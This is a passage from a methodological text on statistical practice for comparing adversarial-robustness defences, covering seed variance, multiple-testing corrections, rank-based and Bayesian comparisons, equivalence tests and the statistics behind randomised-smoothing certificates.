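The largest seed variation comes from a study of certified robustness, which here means the share of images for which a program proves that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed and stopping each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verification program on the same 100 test images for every network, with up to five minutes per image.

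At a budget of 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On a second dataset, photographs of the Martian surface with or without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. They conclude that the published improvements are probably unconvincing.

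The networks differed on MNIST by more than the small number of images can explain. With 100 images, the standard error near 54% is about 5 points, far below 28.9. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and compared how the ten networks did on each. The correlation was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other.

But the comparison with the 11 papers isn't valid, because Le and Cao used ordinary training. The papers propose methods for producing networks that a program can certify, and nobody in this study measured how much their results vary between seeds. The variation could be much smaller, as it is for adversarial training under attack, or it could be large.

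The choice of budget may account for much of the 28.9 points. The average certified share was 81.6% at a budget of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008, so it fell by about 30 points with each increase of 0.001. Most images are close to the limit of what the network tolerates at such a budget, so one ordinary network could score about 30 points higher than another at the same budget by tolerating changes only 0.001, or about 14%, larger. Some of the variation may also come from the program, which can fail to find a proof in five minutes for an image on which the network is robust.

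Even if the value of $\sigma$ is correct, a gain smaller than $\sigma$ can be convincing, because the standard error of a difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. A gain of half a standard deviation can be well supported if the researchers trained enough networks, but readers of the 11 papers can't tell whether the researchers did. Le and Cao's results do show that small variation in clean accuracy doesn't guarantee small variation in robustness, and they support the request for intervals in future papers.

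### Reporting the best run

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) explain in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that publishing only the best of several training runs makes methods hard to compare, because the expected best result rises with the number of runs. Papers often don't report that number. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. The standard deviation measured for the WideResNet was 0.39 points, so the best of ten runs would beat a typical run of an identical method by 0.6 points on average.

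Choosing the best run is reasonable if the developer will deploy that very network, but the developer should choose it on one set of images and measure it on another. Bajgar and colleagues give the expected result on the second set as

$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the results over all runs on the second set, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the two sets. The factor $m_n$ is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten. If $\rho$ is zero, choosing the best run on the first set does not improve the expected result on the second.

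For Le and Cao's MNIST networks, the correlation between the two halves was so high that the best network on one half would probably also be among the best on the other. On the Mars photographs, the correlation fell as low as 0.31 at one budget. The best of ten networks would then be only about half a standard deviation above the average on new images, instead of one and a half. With ten networks, the correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. A developer in that position can still deploy the chosen network, but should publish its result on the second set, the average over all ten runs, and the number of runs.

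## Combining results across classifiers and datasets

McNemar's test compared the two filters in front of one classifier. The team has tested them in front of eight classifiers on each of two datasets, which makes 16 *blocks*. A block is a setting in which the team measures all the defences it wants to compare, here one classifier on one dataset. The right way to combine the blocks depends on the question the team wants to answer.

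| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does A usually do better than B? | Sign test or Wilcoxon test |
| Do several defences differ, and which pairs? | Friedman test, then comparisons of pairs |
| On how many of the tested classifiers is A better? | Partial-conjunction test |
| On which of them? | Holm's procedure |
| How large is A's average lead over a wider group of classifiers? | Mixed-effects model or a Bayesian version of it |

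### Two defences on several classifiers

For its main comparison, the team averages A's lead over B across seeds and datasets to get one number per classifier. Suppose the eight leads, in percentage points, are +2.0, +1.6, +1.3, +1.0, +0.8, +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2.

The *sign test* uses only the number of wins. If neither filter tended to do better, A and B would be equally likely to win on each classifier, as in a fair coin flip. Eight fair flips give at least seven heads or at least seven tails 7% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.07.

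The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the differences. The team ranks them from 1 (smallest) to 8 (largest), ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the classifiers on which B won. B won only on the classifier with the smallest difference, so the sum is 1. There are 256 ways to give eight ranks a plus or minus sign. Only two of them produce a sum of 1 or less, and two more are equally extreme in B's favour, so the p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. If B had won only on the classifier with the largest difference, the sum would have been 8 and the p-value 0.20. The sign test gives 0.07 in both cases.

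With more than about ten blocks, evaluators usually replace this counting with a normal approximation. If $W$ is the sum of the ranks for one side and $q$ the number of blocks, the test compares

$$z=\frac{W-\dfrac{q(q+1)}{4}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{q(q+1)(2q+1)}{24}}}$$

with a standard normal distribution, with a small adjustment for ties.

The Wilcoxon test assumes that the leads are spread symmetrically around their centre. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, point out that its p-values are unreliable when this assumption is false, and that researchers rarely check it. It would fail if a filter helped most classifiers slightly and a few a lot. The sign test doesn't make this assumption, which is a reason to report both tests.

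Neither test can give a significant result at the 0.05 level with five classifiers. The smallest possible two-sided p-value, reached if A wins on all five, is 2/32 = 0.0625, the probability that a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row. With six classifiers, the minimum is 0.031.

The tests also don't show how large A's advantage is. The average lead is 0.95 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.5 based on the t-distribution. This interval assumes that the leads are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with only eight values. Like both tests, it also assumes that the eight classifiers are independent.

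### Several defences at once

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Wilcoxon test for comparing two learning methods over several datasets and the *Friedman test* for comparing more than two. For defences, the team ranks all of them within each block, giving 1 to the best and splitting the ranks equally when there is a tie. It then averages each defence's ranks over the blocks. With $k$ defences, $N$ blocks and an average rank of $\bar r_j$ for defence $j$, Friedman's statistic is

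$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar r_j^{\,2}-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

If the defences were all equally good, their average ranks would be close together and the statistic would be small. Suppose the team adds two older filters, C and D, and the average ranks over eight classifiers are 1.5 for A, 2.0 for B, 2.75 for C and 3.75 for D. The statistic is 13.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the four filters probably don't all perform equally well.

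The Friedman test doesn't show which filters differ. The usual next step is the *Nemenyi test*, which treats two defences as different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$\mathrm{CD}=q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q_\alpha$ adjusts for the number of pairs compared. For four defences at the 5% level it is 2.569, so with eight classifiers the critical difference is 1.66 ranks. D is significantly worse than A (a gap of 2.25) and B (a gap of 1.75). No other pair differs significantly. Demšar also introduced a diagram that places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those whose gap is below the critical difference.

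*Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2016) discusses a serious weakness of average ranks, which is that the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on all eight classifiers. If C and D always do worse than both, A has an average rank of 1 and B of 2. The gap of 1 is below the critical difference of 1.66, so A isn't significantly better. If C and D instead always come between A and B, B's average rank is 4 and the gap of 3 is significant, even though the results of A and B haven't changed. A developer could make a new defence look significantly better than a rival by adding defences that rank between them.

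Benavoli, Corani and Mangili's suggested remedy, as Wainer (2022) explains in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, is to run a Wilcoxon test on each pair separately and then correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 0.05 threshold by that number. Four filters make six pairs, so the threshold for each is 0.0083. With eight classifiers, the smallest possible two-sided Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0078, so a filter has to beat another on all eight to be significantly better.

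A team that compares only its own new filter with the three others needs three tests. The threshold is then 0.0167, so the new filter can pass with a p-value of 0.0156 even if it loses narrowly on one classifier. The team has to choose between this plan and comparing every pair before it sees the results. García and Herrera's *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* offers more powerful procedures than Demšar's for comparing every pair.

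### How many classifiers does the defence help?

A may do better on average because it does much better on a few classifiers. To estimate how many classifiers it is better on, the team can start with a one-sided McNemar p-value for each classifier. A one-sided test counts only results in A's favour as evidence. Suppose the p-values on the first dataset, from smallest to largest, are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40.

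Seven of the eight p-values are below 0.05, so the team might report that filter A is better on seven classifiers. But each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the filters are equally good. With eight independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapt a method from medical and genetic statistics that limits this risk. The *partial-conjunction test* examines the claim that A is truly better on at least $u$ of $N$ classifiers. The team sets aside the $u-1$ smallest p-values as if they were all real differences. The claim is then true if at least one of the remaining $N-u+1$ is real too, so the team tests whether those remaining p-values could all be due to chance. In the Bonferroni form, the p-value for the claim is

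$$p^{u/N}=(N-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

where $p_{(u)}$ is the $u$-th smallest p-value, which is the smallest of those remaining. The team starts with $u=1$ and continues until the result exceeds 0.05.

*Holm's procedure* identifies which classifiers show a significant difference. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The differences for all classifiers before that point count as significant.

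| $u$ | p-value | Partial-conjunction p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.090 | 0.0167 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0.0250 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0500 |

Both methods stop after five classifiers. The team can say with 95% confidence that A is better on at least five of the eight, and Holm's procedure identifies these as the five with the smallest p-values. A may also be better on the other three, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say so.

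Another form of the test, based on a method of Fisher's, combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest:

$$p^{u/N}=P\!\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)}\ge-2\sum_{i=u}^{N}\ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

Fisher's form would support a difference on six classifiers. It is often more powerful because several moderately small p-values can add up to strong evidence. Dror and colleagues give an example with two programs that analyse sentence structure, tested on seven kinds of text. Only two p-values were below 0.05, but four of the others were below 0.1, and Fisher's form supported a difference on at least five of the seven kinds.

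Fisher's form is valid only if the tests are independent, and the team's tests aren't, because all eight classifiers were tested on the same images. If the sample contains many images that suit A, several of the p-values will be lower together, and Fisher's form would treat that one accident as several independent pieces of evidence. Bonferroni's form remains valid because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however closely the tests are related. The team should therefore report five classifiers.

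Dror and colleagues checked the methods by simulating 100 tests with no real difference, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often each method reported a difference on at least one dataset.

| Method | Independent tests | Partly correlated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Counting p-values below 0.05 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Fisher's form | 2.1% | 23.4% |
| Bonferroni's form | 0.1% | 4.6% |

By their own formula, counting should have gone wrong in 99.4% of the runs with independent tests. They don't explain the gap between this and 96.3%, which is too large to be chance, but counting fails badly at either rate. In the correlated case, 34 tests were independent and the rest formed two groups with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. Even this moderate correlation made Fisher's form overstate the number about five times as often as it should.

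Their real examples show that the direction of each test matters too. In one, they compared two ways of classifying product reviews on 12 combinations of training and test data that shared four test sets. Counting gave ten combinations and Bonferroni's form gave six. But the p-values were evidently two-sided, since one was 0.95 even though the new method was slightly ahead. Halving them, as is appropriate for a one-sided claim, raises Bonferroni's result to ten as well.

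In another example, Holm's procedure identified six languages in which one method for labelling parts of speech supposedly outperformed another, but it was less accurate in three of them. A small two-sided p-value shows only that two methods differ, so an evaluator also has to check which performed better.

The count of classifiers that the defence helped applies only to the eight the team tested, because each p-value reflects only the choice of images. The count also doesn't measure the size of the lead. With enough images, a lead of a tenth of a point would count as much as one of ten points.

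### Eight classifiers from three families

On the first dataset, A led on all eight classifiers, though only slightly on the last. A fair coin lands heads eight times in a row with probability 1/256, so the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.004. This would be strong evidence that A usually beats B if the eight classifiers were independent draws from the group the team wants to describe.

The results from the eight classifiers aren't independent, because the classifiers come from only three families: four residual networks, two transformers and two other convolutional networks. If filter A works better than filter B on one residual network, it probably does on the other three as well. In the extreme case, the same filter would always win on every classifier in a family, and the team would have only three independent results. Three wins out of three give a one-sided p-value of 0.125.

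The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose A's leads on two classifiers from the same family have a correlation of $\rho$, and leads on classifiers from different families are unrelated. The average over the team's eight classifiers is then as precise as an average over

$$\frac{8}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of four classifiers. Adding more residual networks would help very little, while one classifier from a new family would help more.

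The same problem affects published results. The filter that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered robust accuracy in all nine of their cases, which would give a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.004. But the cases were three attacks on each of three networks. With one result per network, the p-value is 0.25, and the three networks had the same architecture.

The team can reduce the problem by averaging related results before running a test, which is why it averaged over the two datasets and three seeds instead of entering 48 separate leads. It could average further, within each family, but the three remaining numbers would be too few for a sign or Wilcoxon test. It would then do better to report the lead in each family and say that three families are too few for a firm claim about other families.

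### Counting attack strengths as blocks

Researchers can also create too many blocks by testing the same models at many attack strengths. In *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization*, Potter, Maxenti and Everett (2023) developed SAWAR, a robust training method for networks that predict the time until an event such as a patient's death. They compared it with five other methods on ten medical datasets, with one trained network per method. They then altered the patients' data with two attacks at 12 strengths, from no change to a change of one standard deviation in each measurement.

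For the Friedman test, Potter and colleagues treated each combination of dataset, attack and strength as a block, which gave them up to 240 blocks from ten datasets. For six methods, the Nemenyi critical difference is 2.38 ranks with ten blocks and 0.49 with 240, so with 240 blocks a gap in average rank can be about a fifth as large and still look significant. Potter and colleagues compared pairs of methods with a different test and corrected for the number of comparisons, but extra blocks make that test more sensitive too.

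The blocks repeat much of the same information. In one set of results, each of the six methods had the same average rank at strengths of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. At strength zero, neither attack changes anything, so a test that includes both attacks counts the same results twice. The correction for multiple comparisons doesn't fix this, because it accounts for the number of pairs and not for related blocks.

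Some of SAWAR's lead remains significant under a stricter analysis that uses one result per dataset. Under the stronger attack, at strengths of 0.2 and above, SAWAR had the best score on all ten datasets by one of the three measures. A sign test against any single rival then gives a p-value of 0.002, or 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for five rivals. But on unaltered data, SAWAR's average rank by the same measure was 1.7 and the next best method's was 1.8, which is no real evidence of a difference.

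The stronger attack also favours SAWAR somewhat. It uses the same technique as SAWAR's training to calculate an upper limit on the harm a change could do. Networks trained with this technique tend to have limits closer to the true harm, so the other methods may look worse than they are. SAWAR also led under the ordinary gradient attack, though by a smaller margin.

Testing several attack strengths is still worthwhile, because the best defence can change with the strength. An evaluator can average the results over all strengths for each dataset, or choose one strength in advance for the main test and show results for the others in a graph.

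### Mixed-effects models

Averaging discards information about how much results vary within a family. A *mixed-effects model* keeps the separate results and estimates each source of variation. It combines fixed factors, such as the defence, with random ones, such as the classifier. For A's lead on classifier $j$ in family $h$, a simple version adds a term for the family to the earlier model of the gain in robust accuracy:

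$$D_{hj}=\mu+f_h+c_{hj}+e_{hj}$$

The new term, $f_h$, is how far a family departs from A's average lead, $\mu$. The term $c_{hj}$ is now how far one classifier departs from its family, and $e_{hj}$ is still measurement error. The model estimates $\mu$ and the spread of each other term, and uses those spreads to calculate the uncertainty of $\mu$.

Suppose the standard deviation of A's lead is 2 points between families and 1 point within a family, including measurement error. The true standard error of the average over the team's eight classifiers is then 1.3 points, but a t-test that treats the eight as independent would typically give about 0.7. An average lead of 2 points would be nearly three standard errors by the t-test, but only about one and a half when the families are taken into account.

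The model can also include a random term for each trained copy of a filter. The team places the same trained copy of A in front of all eight classifiers, so an unusually good copy raises all eight leads together, and adding classifiers doesn't average this out. The random term accounts for this variation between copies, although three copies give only a rough estimate of its size.

Having only three families is a greater obstacle, because a model can't reliably estimate from them how much leads vary between families, which makes its standard error for $\mu$ uncertain too. Two datasets are even less informative, so the team should treat the dataset as a fixed factor and limit its claim to those two. Mixed-effects models also usually assume normal distributions, which would be wrong if a filter worked well on most classifiers and failed completely on a few.

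### The case against significance tests

All the tests so far compute a p-value under a null hypothesis. Benavoli and colleagues argue in *Time for a Change* that machine-learning researchers should stop using such tests to compare methods. Demšar, who had recommended the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests ten years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

Their main objection is that a p-value isn't the probability that one method is better, which is what researchers want to know. They also argue that the null hypothesis is almost always false, because no two methods have exactly the same accuracy. With enough data, even a trivial difference therefore becomes statistically significant.

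They illustrate this with two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and a refinement of it called AODE, on a hepatitis dataset. With 15 measurements of the difference in accuracy, the p-value was 0.077. With all 100, it was 0.048, although the average difference was only 0.2 points.

A large p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Benavoli and colleagues quote a paper that presented the absence of a significant difference as a remarkable finding. They also object that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary and that a p-value combines the size of a difference with the amount of data.

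### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible difference between the methods is before the experiment. Updating it with the data gives a *posterior distribution*, which researchers use to calculate the probability that one method is better. Benavoli and colleagues also define a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. For accuracy, they set this range at one percentage point in either direction.

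They compared five classifiers over 54 datasets with a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test, which estimates the probability that each outcome is the most likely one on a new dataset of the same kind. The table shows four of the ten comparisons, with the ordinary Wilcoxon p-values.

| First method / second method | P-value | First better by over a point | Within a point | Second better by over a point |
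|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes / AODE | 0.000001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Decision tree / modified version of it | Below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AODE / hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Naive Bayes / decision tree | 0.46 | 23% | 0% | 77% |

The p-values alone don't show which pairs are equivalent in practice. The two versions of the decision tree differ significantly but are almost certainly equivalent in practice. The last two p-values are both far from significant, but one of those pairs is probably equivalent and the other probably isn't.

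In the first row, AODE was more accurate on 44 of the 54 datasets, but the two methods were within one point of each other on half of the 54. So even a probability of 90% doesn't mean that AODE was much better everywhere.

Benavoli and colleagues prefer a more detailed method when there is time to run it, a *hierarchical model*, which is a mixed-effects model with prior distributions. It assumes that the true differences on the datasets vary around an overall average, and it uses the results from all the datasets to improve each estimate. If a measurement is noisy and far from the average, the model moves the estimate towards the average.

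Suppose A leads by 6 points on one classifier and by 1 point on average. If the measurement error and the true variation between classifiers both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a simple model with normal distributions estimates the true lead on that classifier at 3.5 points, halfway between the two. This guards against reading too much into the best result in a table. Benavoli and colleagues' model pulls extreme results toward the average less, because it allows for occasional datasets that are truly unusual.

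### What can be said in reply

Several of these objections are to careless uses of significance tests, and reporting a confidence interval answers some of them. For a single dataset, the prior that Benavoli and colleagues use makes their Bayesian test numerically the same as the ordinary one. On the hepatitis data, they conclude that the two classifiers are equivalent because the whole posterior distribution lies within one point of zero. The ordinary confidence interval also lies within that range, so a researcher using it would have reached the same conclusion. The improvement came from asking whether the difference exceeds one point instead of whether it is exactly zero.

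Significance tests can also address that question. Wainer notes that equivalence tests exist for this purpose, though machine-learning researchers rarely use them. The team could decide in advance that a lead of less than one point doesn't matter, then check whether the confidence interval for A's lead lies entirely above one point, entirely within one point of zero, or neither.

Some significance tests also offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. If the individual p-values are valid, the Bonferroni form of the partial-conjunction test has at most a 5% chance of overstating how many classifiers the defence helps. A Bayesian probability, by contrast, depends on the model as well as the data. When AODE was compared with the decision tree, the Bayesian Wilcoxon test gave a 91% probability that AODE was better by more than a point, while the hierarchical model gave 46%. Benavoli and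 colleagues explain that the hierarchical model accounts for the uncertainty within each dataset. That is a good reason to prefer it, but a reader who saw only the 91% would not know how much the result depended on the choice of model.

The choice of prior mattered much less there. Under two extreme priors, the 91% changed only to 89% and 92%, but Benavoli and colleagues had 54 datasets. The team has three families of classifiers, so the prior for the variation between families could affect the result considerably. The team should try several priors and report how much the result changes.

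Wainer, who also favours Bayesian methods, further objects that Benavoli and colleagues give no detailed justification for the one-point margin, and that a change of one point matters more at 98% accuracy than at 79%. Likewise, raising robust accuracy from 1% to 2% is of little use, while raising it from 98% to 99% halves the number of successful attacks.

Wainer's own method avoids differences in accuracy by counting wins. It gives each method $i$ an ability $w_i$, and the probability that method $i$ beats method $j$ on a dataset is

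$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

A Bayesian model estimates each defence's ability from a table of wins and losses. It can handle missing results, for which Wainer finds no agreed solution among the usual significance tests. If a result is missing because a training recipe failed to converge, the evaluator still has to decide whether to count it as a loss. The model also ignores the size of each win or loss, so a defence with many narrow wins and a few disastrous losses can rank above its competitors.

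None of these Bayesian methods solves the problem of related classifiers. The Bayesian Wilcoxon test and the hierarchical model both treat the datasets as separate draws from one population. If the team treated its eight classifiers this way, four similar residual networks would again count as four independent pieces of evidence. To avoid this, the team would have to add a level for classifier families to the hierarchical model, as in the mixed-effects model.

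## What a significance test can and cannot establish

Suppose the team has run its planned comparison, accounted for the classifiers being related, and found that filter A beats filter B with a p-value of 0.01. If the test was sound, the team can conclude that A's lead is larger than chance would readily explain, for the attacks and classifiers tested and for data of this kind. "Chance" here covers only the variation that the test took into account, such as the choice of images in McNemar's test.

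Papers often draw stronger conclusions than this from a p-value, whether it is small or large.

### Significant gains against a weak attack

Suppose the team attacks both filters twice, in front of one classifier and on the same 10,000 images. These figures are invented:

| Attack | Filter A | Filter B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 55% | 45% | +10 points |
| Stronger | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

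Even without pairing, each difference has a 95% margin of error of less than 1.5 points, and both p-values are far below one in a million. Both tests are correct because each compares accuracy under only one attack. The stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on the robustness of both filters, so its results are the better guide, and B is more accurate under it. An even stronger attack could change the order again.

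More images wouldn't have corrected the team's choice of filter, because the test used only the weaker attack. With a million images, the interval for filter A's lead would run from about 9.9 to 10.1 points, and the team would be even more confident in the wrong filter.

Carlini and colleagues explain why random sampling is a poor way to look for rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker searches for inputs that fail instead of trying them at random. A random sample of a few hundred inputs can be enough to estimate average performance, but it doesn't give the worst case.

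Testing with a weak attack can cause a large error. One published defence detects altered images, and its developers reported a robust accuracy of 99%. On 1,000 images, that result would have a 95% interval from 98.2% to 99.5%. But their attack tried to fool only the classifier and not the detector. When Zimmermann and colleagues attacked both together, robust accuracy fell below 12%.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the null hypothesis for a defence should be that it isn't robust, just as mathematicians don't accept a theorem until somebody proves it. The null hypothesis in McNemar's test is instead that two systems do equally well against the attacks in the experiment. Rejecting it leaves open the possibility that neither system is robust. To argue against that possibility, the team testing the defence needs evidence about the attack, such as whether it has converged and whether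 it finds planted errors.

### An average gain and the weakest classifier

In another invented example, the team measures robust accuracy with each filter in front of four classifiers:

| Classifier | Filter B | Filter A | Gain from using A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First residual network | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Second residual network | 42% | 52% | +10 points |
| Other convolutional network | 41% | 51% | +10 points |
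| Vision transformer | 38% | 28% | −10 points |

A's average is five points higher than B's. With 10,000 images, the standard error of that difference is at most 0.7 points, so the difference would be highly significant in a test over images. If attackers target the four classifiers equally often, A is the better choice, because their average success rate is about 55% against A and 60% against B.

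An attacker who can choose the target would choose the transformer, and A raises the success rate there from 62% to 72%. This kind of choice is realistic. Someone trying to get a malicious file into a company may be able to send it to any of several offices that use different detectors. For such an attacker, the team should compare the lowest robust accuracy with each filter:

$$\min_j R_{A,j}=28\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_j R_{B,j}=38\%$$

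The loss on the transformer matters because it was already the weakest classifier. If its accuracy had fallen from 70% to 60% instead, the lowest accuracy would have risen from 40% to 50%, and A would have been the better choice against this attacker too.

If the attacker can also choose a different target for each image, the system's robustness is the share of images that all four classifiers get right. With filter A, this could be anything from 0% to 28%, depending on whether the classifiers fail on the same images. Calculating the exact share requires the result for each image, not just the percentages in the table.

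The team can claim that A is better than B on every tested classifier only if the one-sided result is significant on each one. This is the last step of the partial-conjunction test. In the earlier example, A led on all eight classifiers but failed this step with a p-value of 0.40.

The lowest measured accuracy also tends to be below that classifier's true accuracy, for the same reason that the best of several training runs tends to look better than it is. If eight classifiers all have a true robust accuracy of 50% and the team tests each on a separate set of 100 images, the lowest result will average about 43%. The team can correct for this by using half of the images to identify the weakest classifier and the other half to measure its accuracy.

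Attackers may be able to choose the kind of change they make to an image as well as the target. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench against several kinds of change. The models' robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average over all the kinds, and 23.5 points lower under the worst kind, than under the usual limit on each pixel value. These drops depend on how large a change is allowed for each kind, since any kind looks dangerous if the limit is generous.

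### No significant difference is not equality

Suppose filter A gets 55 of 100 images right and filter B gets 50 of another 100. The p-value is about 0.5. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −9 to 19 percentage points, so the filters could be equally good, or A could be much better.

Niloy and Rahaman report that a language model's size does not predict its robustness to jailbreaks. They found a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12), but they had only seven models. A rough 95% interval for the correlation is −0.95 to 0.3, so their data are compatible with a very strong tendency for larger models to resist better, and also with a weak tendency in the opposite direction.

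They also compared two versions of Llama, whose attack success rates were 17.2% and 18.4% according to a judge that assessed the content of the answers. The p-value was 0.73, but the confidence interval for the difference is more informative. If the two sets of 250 answers are treated as separate samples, it runs from about −5 to 8 percentage points. This rules out the 24-point gap measured with their faulty judge, but not a gap of five points.

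To show that two defences are nearly equal, an evaluator can use an *equivalence test*. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and needs both to be significant at the 0.05 level. With $\hat d$ for the measured difference and SE for its standard error, this means

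$$\hat d-1.645\,\mathrm{SE}>-\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat d+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}<\Delta$$

In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

In the earlier McNemar example, A led by 0.7 points with a paired standard error of 0.28, so the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.2. If the team had chosen a margin of two points, it could conclude that the filters are equivalent for its purposes, even though McNemar's test found a significant difference. Both results can hold because A is probably better, but by less than two points. With a margin of one point, the team couldn't conclude equivalence.

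The team has to choose the margin before it sees the interval, or it could pick 1.2 afterwards and pass. The margin should reflect how much a difference would matter in use. For example, a team might accept losing one point of robust accuracy for a filter that runs ten times as fast. It would then need only one of the two tests, the one that rules out a larger loss, since it wouldn't mind if the faster filter turned out to be more robust.

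Equivalence tests can require many images. Suppose two filters are equally accurate and the team wants an 80% chance of showing that they are within two percentage points of each other. If the filters disagree on 7.7% of the images, as A and B did, a paired comparison needs about 1,650 images. Without pairing, and with accuracies near 50%, the team needs about 10,700 images for each filter.

### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

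A threshold of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5% only if the evaluator would have run and reported the same test whatever the data looked like. Suppose the filters are equally good, and the evaluator tries five attacks at four budgets each and reports the combination that most favours A. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant in A's favour is about 40%. The chance is lower if the tests share images, but still well above the 2.5% for a single planned test.

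Dropping a classifier can have the same effect. In the team's main comparison, A won on seven of eight classifiers, which gave a sign-test p-value of 0.07. Without the classifier on which A lost, A wins on all seven and the p-value falls to 0.016. There may be a good reason to leave a classifier out, such as failed training, but the team should write down the rule for exclusions in advance and report any it makes.

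The definition of success can also affect the results. Niloy and Rahaman counted an answer as harmful if their judge rated it either "harmful" or "partial", and they state that they chose this rule after seeing the judge's ratings. Under this rule, 29.1% of attacks succeeded. If only "harmful" counts, 2.6% did, and one model, Phi-4, moves from fifth most vulnerable to second. They published both sets of figures, so readers can judge how much the results depend on the rule. They did not correct their 21 comparisons between models for multiple testing.

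A team can follow a strict plan and still keep improving its attacks if it develops them on one set of images and runs the final versions on another. When an attack fails, a careful evaluator looks for the reason and tries another, so the choice of attack depends on earlier results. The p-value from the second set is still valid for the final attacks because the team didn't use those images to choose them. If somebody finds a better attack later, the team should report the new result for both filters and say that it wasn't part of the plan.

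### A statistical bound inside a proof

Sampling can help prove worst-case robustness in one kind of defence, randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. A theorem covers every change the attacker could make within a certain distance, and the defender uses statistics only to estimate a probability that appears in the theorem.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the underlying classifier answers with class A when the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance $r$, the probability of answer A may fall, but not below

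$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Class A remains the most common answer as long as this is above one half, which holds when $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the underlying classifier works. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) states it for any function, deterministic or random.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender uses a lower confidence limit, $\underline{p_A}$. The certified radius is

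$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the procedure:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies to guess the most common class.
2. Classify a large number of new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for its probability from the binomial distribution.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

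The second step uses new copies because choosing the class and testing it on the same sample would again be selection after seeing the results.

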